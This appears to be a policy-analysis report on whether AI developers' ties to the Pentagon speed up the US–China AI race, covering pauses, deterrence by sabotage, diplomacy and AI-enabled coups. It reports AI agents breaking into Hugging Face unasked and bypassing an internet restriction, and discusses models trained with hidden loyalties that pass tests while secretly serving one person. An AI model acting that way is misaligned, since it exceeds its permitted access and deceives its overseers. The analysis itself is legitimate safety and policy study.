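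Commercial competition alone seems able to drive the race. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that OpenAI's revenue is growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and thezvi takes the prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. That would push Anthropic to hurry even if it had no ties to the Pentagon.

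### The race with China as a reason not to regulate

Indirect effects could be much bigger than the payments. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes how the race with China shaped an executive order that would have set up a voluntary system for federal agencies to review advanced models before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release.

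So the China argument affected policy, but it probably had little effect on the speed of AI development in this case, because the review was voluntary and would have delayed releases more than research. A March 2026 proposal may matter more. In it, the White House asked Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI and to stop states from regulating AI development, partly because of its "key foreign policy and national security implications". Some state rules might otherwise have slowed developers.

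It's much less clear that the companies' ties to the military produced this policy. Anthropic, which the Pentagon excluded, benefits from the lack of regulation just as OpenAI does. And according to Politico, whose report Ferguson cites, the May order stalled because David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed it. Sacks is a venture capitalist who invests in defence technology, but many investors with no defence holdings also dislike regulation.

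Lobbying figures support the same conclusion. The nine firms that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists studied increased their spending on defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI rules and is backed by an OpenAI co-founder and Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in one year. It warns that regulation would let China take the lead. The industry can evidently make that argument without working through the Pentagon, although military contracts may make it sound more convincing.

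Officials do talk about speed. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force and has ordered faster, riskier ways of buying technology, and another Pentagon official promised companies that "the Department's checkbook is open" if they moved quickly. When the Super Intelligence Force first met in October 2026, RedState (2026), a conservative news site, reported that Trump did not want politics to stunt the industry while the country was racing China. Such statements are good evidence of what officials want, and they may worry Chinese readers regardless of what the contracts contain.

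### Power, permits and chips

Federal help with electricity and land began before the contracts. In January 2025 Joe Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites where companies could build large AI data centres, and that July Trump signed an order to speed up permits for data centres. Both presidents gave national security as one of their reasons.

This help could ease a real shortage. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to a count Ferguson cites. But a faster federal permit doesn't overcome a county's refusal to rezone farmland. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much sooner any model arrived because of federal help. A developer also doesn't need a defence contract to benefit, since the same power line can supply computing for Claude's business customers or for the Pentagon.

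Chip export controls have a stronger military rationale. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China, saying that China would use them to modernize its armed forces. The restrictions came several weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and nearly three years before the contracts, so developers' current ties to the Pentagon can't have caused them.

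The controls were meant to widen the American lead, but they don't directly speed up American developers. Chinese developers seem to be short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

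China has also responded by trying harder to make its own chips. In May 2024 it set up a third national chip fund, worth about $47 billion. It set up the first two in 2014 and 2019, so it wanted self-sufficiency before the 2022 controls, but the controls made that goal far more urgent. China's reaction to the controls is better documented than its reaction to any other American policy considered here.

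### Has China responded to American military AI?

In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, found that its strategists had studied American projects and plans closely, and that this shaped their early ideas about AI. This doesn't show that American contracts with commercial developers changed what China builds. China made its main commitments before those contracts. Xi made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 the government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

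Six weeks after the Pentagon's awards in 2025, China's cabinet published its "AI Plus" plan, which called for AI across industry, science and public services. The Chinese premier had already announced the initiative in March 2024, so the timing is not good evidence that the plan was a response to the awards.

Epoch AI's scores show no sign that the contracts led China to speed up its AI development. If they had, one might expect Chinese models to improve faster afterwards. The best Chinese model's score rose by 19.4 points in the year to late July 2025, from 125.3 to 144.8, and by 12.6 points in the following year, to 157.3. However, the earlier year includes the jump that came with reasoning models, and a government programme could take longer than a year to show results. It might also produce military systems that no public test covers.

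Specialists on China disagree about whether its leaders are racing towards AGI. Some take the AI Plus plan as evidence that the leaders mainly want useful AI throughout the economy. Others point out that Liang has made AGI his company's goal, and that the state could quickly back such a developer. There is also disagreement about how much being first matters in the race. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it widely, and that China is worse at this than its scientific output suggests. Published Chinese defence budgets don't list spending on AI, so outsiders may not be able to settle these questions soon.

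### The pauses of 2026

In August and September 2026, American developers stopped some of their training, even though their products were more deeply embedded in government than ever. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Three days later, ChatGPT joined the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after another agent bypassed a restriction on internet access, OpenAI halted further training in which its most capable models used tools.

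The pauses suggest that developers with military ties can still slow down. OpenAI paused even though it had a classified agreement. Anthropic's pause looked much the same, though it had lost its place on the classified networks, so security failures seem to have mattered more than either company's standing with the Pentagon. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's prospectus also discloses a delay in training a powerful model over security concerns.

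But these decisions required fairly little sacrifice. Epoch AI finds that the best models improve by 14 points a year, and at that rate the leading Chinese model of July 2026 was four or five months behind the American record. A company can stop for two weeks without losing a lead of that size to China, though it may lose ground to an American rival. Anthropic's pause didn't visibly slow it down either. The company completed two new models between mid-August and late October, the period METR's review covered. Nobody yet knows whether a developer with military customers would stop for six months, or whether the government would let it.

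### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb programme began largely because scientists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg that convinced its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one. The programme continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because his original reason for working on the bomb had gone, but almost none of his colleagues left. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, later testified that they had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

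A race can therefore continue after the rival that prompted it has dropped out. By 1944 the Manhattan Project's organizers had spent a great deal of money, were close to having a weapon, and had other uses for it. The United States was still at war with Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. If American developers learned that China had given up on AGI, the people working on military AI might well find other reasons to continue.

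The Manhattan Project is an imperfect example because the war with Japan, as well as momentum, gave it a reason to continue. AI also differs because it has a large civilian market. The Manhattan Project had one customer, which could have shut it down by withdrawing funding. If the Pentagon stopped buying AI, the developers would lose perhaps 1% of their revenue and keep racing each other. On this comparison, military momentum adds less to the AI race than it did to the bomb's development. It could matter much more if governments came to own the leading projects.

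### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence analysts warned that the Soviets might have as many as 500 long-range missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the resulting "missile gap". In September 1961, satellite photographs helped analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians think the true number was about four. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

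The people with the most to gain tended to give the most alarming estimates. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new U.S. missiles, expected far more Soviet missiles than the Army or the Navy did. This precedent is a reason to worry about the Pentagon asking AI developers to forecast what future models will be able to do.

The comparison with the missile gap is weaker where information about AI is better. Anyone can try the leading Chinese models, many of them published in full, and groups such as Epoch score them within weeks. Americans in 1958 had nothing like this. A similar misjudgment could more easily arise about systems that companies or armies keep secret, and METR's findings show how far a developer's internal models can depart from the public trend. The politics also differ. Kennedy said that the country was behind and had to catch up, while Trump delayed the May order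 because the country was ahead. If leaders treat both positions as reasons to hurry, better estimates of China's progress may do less to calm the race than better estimates of Soviet missiles did in 1961.

### How each channel fares

"Weak" here means that the available evidence counts against a large effect, and "untested" that nobody has good evidence either way.

| Channel | Verdict | Main reason |
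|---|---|---|
| Contract payments | Weak | They come to about 1% of revenue or less, and the public trend did not change after July 2025 |
| Prospect of future government business | Weak | Investors kept backing Anthropic after the Pentagon excluded it |
| Help with power and permits | Untested | Presidents gave security reasons for it, but nobody has measured the time saved |
| Lighter regulation because of China | Supported as an influence on policy, weak as an effect of the ties | Trump gave this reason in May 2026, but excluded companies benefit equally |
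| Lobbying by defence suppliers | Weak so far | Defence lobbying is small beside the industry's general campaign against regulation |
| Chip export controls | Supported as a spur to Chinese chip-making, untested as a cause of faster AI | China expanded its chip programme, but the controls predate the contracts and also hold its developers back |
| Chinese response to the contracts | Untested | China's main plans came earlier, and its military AI spending is secret |
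| Fear caused by secrecy | Untested for AI | The missile gap shows that it can happen, but public models make AI easier to judge |

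## Could closer ties make the race slower or safer?

A country could stop for six months to check that its AI systems were safe if it were two years ahead, but not if it were two months ahead. Many people who want developers to work more closely with national security institutions start from this difference. They agree that a race is dangerous but expect one anyway, and they think only a government can protect a lead long enough for anyone to use it for safety work.

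### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the boldest version of this case in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research and go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in perhaps a year. Researchers would have to keep control of systems much smarter than themselves during that year, and he wanted them to be able to slow down at the most dangerous moments.

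Aschenbrenner's argument begins with military power. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition lost 292 soldiers while Iraq lost tens of thousands, which he attributes to a technological lead of 20 or 30 years. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, would fit decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

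He also thought China could catch up. It had built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and it could steal technology it hadn't developed itself. He wrote that someone could explain the key ideas behind a leading model in an hour-long call, and that American companies guarded their secrets so badly that theft was almost trivial. He didn't believe a start-up could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, so he expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

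Aschenbrenner argued that the United States would then give up part of its lead, perhaps by waiting six months when AI progress was fastest or by moving much of its computing power to alignment research. Once China could see that it had lost, the United States would offer it a promise of non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for accepting safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. He thought a treaty signed while the race was still close would collapse, because either side could secretly restart and gain a permanent advantage within months.

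More than two years later, the United States has contracts, a voluntary accord and a task force, but no such project. By Epoch AI's scores, the US lead in mid-2026 was four or five months, far short of the two years Aschenbrenner hoped for. American developers also worry about distillation, in which a rival pays for access to a model and trains its own on the answers. This requires no spies, so better-guarded buildings don't prevent it.

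Restricting who may use a model offers more protection, and the government can order it without a contract. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk about three months earlier. The protection Aschenbrenner wanted may therefore depend more on the government's legal powers than on whether a developer sells to the military.

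### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei's plan for an "entente", from his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), relies on a coalition of democracies instead of one national project. The coalition would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making machines from its rivals. It would use AI to gain clear military superiority, if only for a while, and offer AI's benefits to any country that supported its aims. As more countries joined, even its worst adversaries would do better to accept its terms than to keep competing.

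This requires the other side to remain short of chips, most countries to value the benefits more than their freedom to stay out, and the democracies to deserve their military superiority.

The assumption about chips is the one best supported by events. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor that governments could control. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, believes China's own chips are probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Anthropic concedes that Chinese models are not far behind American ones, despite the gap in computing power. There is less support for the assumption about democracies, since the government meant to lead the coalition tried to cut off Amodei's own company, Anthropic,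 for refusing to lift limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei again made a version of this case, writing that restricting chip sales to China would give democracies a "buffer" in which to build more carefully (covered in Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks*, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed with him about export controls but thought that describing the situation so adversarially was unlikely to produce good results.

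### "Pacing the frontier"

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to IFP, a Washington think tank. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing AI development when necessary. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand them.

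The letter did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Some wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that people would have to coordinate to slow the race if they were to survive. His colleague Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Aschenbrenner had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same comparison.

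Two months later Amodei (2026) adopted the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a group without being asked. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He argued that developers should slow the improvement of their models, which he distinguished from halting it, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

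He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on their rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in the evaluators.

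In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added an outline for legislation that includes "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also wants to keep the export controls while talking to China. So he hasn't abandoned the entente's goal of staying ahead. Under the original plan, democracies would race ahead and then offer terms from a position of strength, but he now wants them to limit their own speed and start talking while their lead is still narrow.

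### How much time can a lead buy?

The New Indian Express opinion piece *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The United States could do both only if China slowed down more.

If American developers stopped and Chinese ones didn't, the mid-2026 lead would last only four or five months. Slowing to half speed would make the lead last twice as long, but the total delay would be the same. That delay is shorter than Aschenbrenner's six-month wait and the year or two Amodei wants.

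Export controls could change this. On Epoch AI's index, the United States led China by about 5 points, and the usual pace was about 14 points a year. Suppose, hypothetically, that the controls cut China's pace by a quarter, to 10.5 points a year. The United States would need two years to gain another 28 points at the usual pace. China would need to gain 33 points to reach the same level, which would take about 3.1 years. American developers could then spend up to 13 months on extra safety work and still reach that level first.

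A single theft of a model's weights could wipe out all that time, which is the best reason for wanting government help with security. But American restraint may reduce the country's lead by less than calculated. The blog post *America First* speculates that slowing American laboratories would probably also slow open models from the rest of the world, perhaps enough to preserve the American lead.

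A lead over China is also of little use to a company whose closest rival is American. If Anthropic waits four months on its own, OpenAI may pass it. Competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, so Amodei's second step needs the government's permission. This is a clear case where closer ties to the state could slow a race, and those ties don't have to involve the armed forces. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a legal limit on the risk a company may run, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, enforced by outside assessors. The group admits that this would take more preparation than simpler rules and might be hard to do well.

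### Should the West have a single project?

Governments could go further and merge the companies. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, examined this in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024).

Merging would end competition between Western companies, though teams inside the merged project might still compete, and regulation could calm a race between separate companies as well. The effect on the race with China is much less clear. A merged project could pool its chips and move faster, or it could become bureaucratic and slow. China might read the merger as a sign that the Americans were now serious, and speed up in response. (Armstrong and colleagues' race model usually favours merging teams, but it has no government that might take fright.)

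A single national project might also be no easier to protect from theft than several companies. If it keeps the same staff and computers, it has about as much to guard as before, and the government could help companies with their security without merging them. A single project might also provoke larger attacks, sooner, and a spy inside it might steal everything the West knew about frontier AI rather than one company's share.

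Hadshar and Davidson were most confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have closer links to the US government and no Western rival to check it, and the rest of the world would probably have less access to advanced AI. For this reason, their best guess was that merging would do more harm than good, though they called the overall question very unclear. They thought people should work on making either arrangement go well before pushing for a merger.

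The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a reason for caution about a single national project. Anthropic could refuse two uses of Claude because it had other customers, and the Pentagon could turn to other companies that sold comparable models. In a single national project, neither side would have had an alternative, so one would have had to give in.

### Does the race defeat its own purpose?

Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that China would do nothing drastic as the American lead grew. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

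Soon after a congressional commission on China proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project for AGI, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argued that racing to build superintelligence would be dangerous. The paper grants that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. These assumptions make racing attractive, but they also imply that China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might prefer to fight before the project succeeded. A close race would also leave little time to make the AI controllable. And if the United States won anyway, the few people in charge of the project could overpower American democracy.

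Someone could escape this reasoning by denying that superintelligence would be decisive. But that person would also lose the main reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a *trust dilemma*. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only because it fears that the other won't. Some invented payoffs for one country make this concrete:

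| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so holding back is better when p is above one half. If the country could detect cheating early enough to recover, being cheated might be worth 0.5 instead of 0, and holding back would then be better when p is above one third. So two governments that distrust each other could still reach an agreement if they could check on each other.

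If a country thinks it could win alone and stay safe, the 2 in the table becomes a 4, and racing is better at every value of p. American officials often talk as if this were the case. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Bessent said of a Chinese lead that nothing else would matter. The New Indian Express piece relates such statements to a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the size of the winner's advantage is the main factor ruling out a deal. In that model, a trailing country stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting off its chips doesn't have the same effect.

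### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to act before anyone wins the AI race. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

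In the form of deterrence that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, a state that fears a rival's AI breakthrough starts by spying on the rival's projects. If it sees a bid for dominance, it can secretly damage training runs by hacking. If that fails, it can attack the data centres' power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres themselves. Because every large project is vulnerable to some of this, no state can expect to win by racing ahead, and each has a reason to hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in roughly this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to state in advance what they would attack and why, build data centres away from cities, and be open enough that nobody strikes by mistake. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because satellites would spot it and rivals would attack it.

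The comparison with nuclear weapons has some serious weaknesses. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that is hard to miss, whereas a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds, on a guess about how close it is. If the saboteur acts too readily, it may start a war over an ordinary product, and if it waits for proof, it may be too late. Sabotage might also gain very little time. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed around a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and carried on. Software is even harder to destroy, because a developer can keep copies of its code and weights in many places. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons would be so dangerous that the rival might not believe a threat to do it.

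Deterrence of this kind also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's wish to lock down the laboratories. If American agencies made developers immune to spying and hacking, China might have to choose between bombing and accepting defeat. It would be safer to protect the weights from theft while still letting rivals see roughly what a project is for, but that would be much harder to arrange. Close ties between a developer and the armed forces make it harder for a rival considering sabotage to judge a project's purpose, because they make any large training run look more like a military programme.

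### Talks between the United States and China

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September 2026, the United States and China made a small agreement. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The dialogue is next due to meet in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence".

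Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng to create the dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He suggested it could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

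Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. No written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. News reports of the summit don't mention a November session of the dialogue.

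A promise to keep humans in military decisions could help prevent an accidental war, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone builds AI. In the week of the summit, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and China threatened to respond. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought after the September summit that its results might already be close to the most the two countries' relationship would allow. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

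Chinese suspicion of American restraint is also strong. The Global Times, a state newspaper, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, assumes that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both sides. Restrictions can serve as a bargaining chip only if the United States would relax or withhold them in return for something. If it intends to keep them whatever China does, as Amodei seems to, they give China no reason to sign.

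### Do such agreements need security agencies?

Governments have usually agreed to limit only what they could monitor. The 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which were much harder to detect from a distance. The SALT agreements of the 1970s, which Amodei cites as a model for a speed limit on AI, covered missiles that satellites could count. The New Indian Express piece points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

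Intelligence agencies could still do part of the job by watching for new data centres, tracing shipments of chips and recruiting people who know about a hidden project. In the payoff table, this raises the value of being cheated from 0 to 0.5. But inspectors have to get inside a known data centre to learn what it is being used for, and a rival would be reluctant to admit foreign spies. Evaluators like the ones Amodei proposes might be more acceptable, and security agencies could help keep a model's weights from leaking during inspections. IFP recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, and wants countries' civilian AI institutes to work on the methods together.

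The incident channel would require less. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones were serious enough to share. He suggested that existing AI safety institutes or new regulators could employ the technical staff. None of this requires a developer to sell anything to a military, and the treasury secretary has led the talks for the American side so far.

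Offensive work could make the channel less useful. According to press reports relayed by the Council on Foreign Relations, by June 2026 Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and Washington called to say it was an accident, Chinese officials would find that harder to believe if they knew that the company's engineers were helping to attack Chinese networks.

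Ties are therefore most likely to slow a race when they protect model weights, let companies slow down together or help to verify an agreement, and when rivals can distinguish these activities from weapons work. Whoever controls the lead must also be willing to use it to slow down. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both want regulations, Mint reports, but in Shenzhen he promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. In May he had put off even a voluntary review of new models on the grounds that the United States was ahead, so a longer lead might make him less inclined to slow down.

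## Would existing institutions stop a government from using AGI to take lasting power?

At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent special forces to shut down the National Assembly. The troops were slow to arrive, and citizens physically kept them out of the main hall. Just after 1 a.m., 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and at about 4:30 Yoon said he would comply. *Making Sense of South Korea’s Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, which gives these times, concludes that South Korean democracy "barely survived".

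Some soldiers refused orders or deliberately stalled, but large parts of the force obeyed, according to GIGA (2025), a German research institute. Yoon had tried to prevent such refusals by putting alumni of his old high school into key posts in the army, the police, the prosecutors' office and the intelligence service. But he still needed many people to act quickly on an order they had good reason to doubt, and too many hesitated. The forum commenter who worried about AI developers' military ties thought this kind of institutional inertia would not be enough protection once people in power could try to establish an AGI dictatorship.

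### Why rulers need other people

Every ruler relies on other people to collect taxes, guard prisoners and count votes. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues use the term *winning coalition* for the supporters a ruler needs to stay in office. Dictators usually have small coalitions of officers, officials and party bosses, while democratic leaders need millions of voters.

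How many supporters a ruler needs affects how the ruler buys their support. A ruler with a hypothetical $1 billion to hand out could give a thousand insiders $1 million each, but could give ten million voters only $100 each. A ruler who needed those voters would do better to spend the money on roads and schools that everyone can use. So if AI let a ruler stay in power with fewer supporters, the ruler would have less reason to treat everyone else well.

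*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about whole populations. States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which helped bring about public education and wider political rights. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its secret police, so it can't treat the part of the population it recruits from too badly.

Officials can obstruct a ruler even when they are only protecting their own careers. If an official asks for an order in writing or sends it to the legal department, the delay gives courts and journalists time to act. But officials also tend to keep obeying whoever holds office out of habit, so a president who lawfully weakens the checks on his power one at a time may meet very little resistance.

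### What the record of coups shows

Political scientists have studied refusal mostly through coups. Powell and Thyne, who keep one of the standard lists, define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other insiders to remove the sitting leader. They count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Excluding the conspiracies, about 54% succeeded.

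Singh's *Seizing Power* studies 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants. It treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the others do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that soldiers can't easily tell whether a coup will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, so they try to guess which side the rest of the army will join. A small force can therefore win if enough people believe it is already winning.

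Capozza points out in *When Coups Win* that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. The success rate of coups, which is near one half, therefore reflects the risk plotters will accept rather than the strength of the government they attack, and it doesn't mean that any given government has an even chance of surviving. If AI made coups easier, there might be more attempts, with about the same share succeeding.

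A president who used AGI to stay in power illegally would be attempting a *self-coup*, in which a sitting leader seizes extra power, typically by using or threatening force against the legislature or the courts. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. The political scientists Chin and Wright, writing in Asia Times, count 46 by democratically elected leaders since 1945, including Yoon's failed attempt in South Korea and a successful one in Tunisia in 2021. Self-coups may be harder to reverse than ordinary coups. The thesis *Leadership Transitions and Survival* finds that leaders who came to power through a coup have much shorter tenures than leaders who extended their own rule.

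According to GIGA, scholars agree that a self-coup needs at least the tacit support of the security forces. This need is the main reason to hope that institutional inertia would stop a government from taking lasting power, but AGI might remove that need.

These datasets leave out much democratic backsliding, in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their power step by step. For example, Chin and Wright don't count a president who gets the legislature and the courts to approve an extension of term limits. Yoon's self-coup followed a period of backsliding in which he used prosecutors against opponents and reversed his predecessor's reforms of the security services. A leader can use lawful or half-lawful steps to choose the people who will later decide whether to obey an unlawful order.

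### How AGI could remove each dependence

The ruler depends on several groups of people, and AI would have to do something different to make each of them unnecessary:

| Whom the ruler needs | How they can obstruct | What AI would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Refuse to fire, arrive late or change sides | Run weapons, robots and surveillance with very few human operators |
| Officials | Ask for written orders, leak or resign | Handle tax cases, permits and investigations |
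| Judges | Declare an order unlawful | Staff the agencies that would otherwise carry out the ruling |
| Taxpayers and workers | Strike, protest or refuse to pay | Produce enough for the state to live on taxes from AI |
| Local governments | Withhold police, records or election results | Let the central government do the work itself |

Officials are probably the easiest to replace with AI, because much of their work already happens on computers. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, warns that if AI staffed the US tax agency, its leaders could open investigations into large numbers of political enemies, and no employee would leak the plan or refuse to take part. He thinks current models can do much of this work, or nearly so. Replacing the agency's staff would not require robots, because the state already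 has police to enforce its decisions.

Soldiers are harder to replace than lawyers because software alone can't clear a crowd from a parliament. An army of robots would take factories and time to build, and until it existed, a ruler would still need soldiers and police for anything violent.

Judges depend on other people to carry out their rulings. If an agency were staffed by AI that obeyed only its director, a court could still declare the agency's conduct unlawful, but the director alone would decide whether the agency complied. State and local governments are a stronger obstacle in the United States than in many countries because they run the elections. After the 2020 election, officials in several states resisted Donald Trump's pressure to change the results. The federal government couldn't take over these officials' work without very visibly breaking the law, but it could use an obedient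 investigative agency to intimidate them.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways a very small group might use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy.

**AI workforces loyal to one leader.** A president or general could replace staff with AI systems that obey him rather than the law or the normal chain of command. In the past, rulers who dismissed people they distrusted had to find competent replacements. Timoneda and his co-authors argue that a failed coup gives a dictator an opening to concentrate power. With AI, a ruler could purge an agency after a failed coup and still have it working the next day.

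Close military ties make this route easier because they bring capable models into the institutions that use force and adapt them to government work. They also give officials reasons to ask for models that refuse less. But a developer's staff can also act as witnesses. Barak says that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon lets the company run its own safeguards and keep its own engineers on site. He works for OpenAI, so his account should be read with some caution. If he is right, a few people who don't work for the president could notice an abuse, which would not be the case if the government built the model entirely by itself.

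Someone inside a developer could train a model to have a hidden loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests but secretly serves one person. If AI systems help design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. This is a danger even if the government is honest, because the person responsible could be a chief executive or an engineer.

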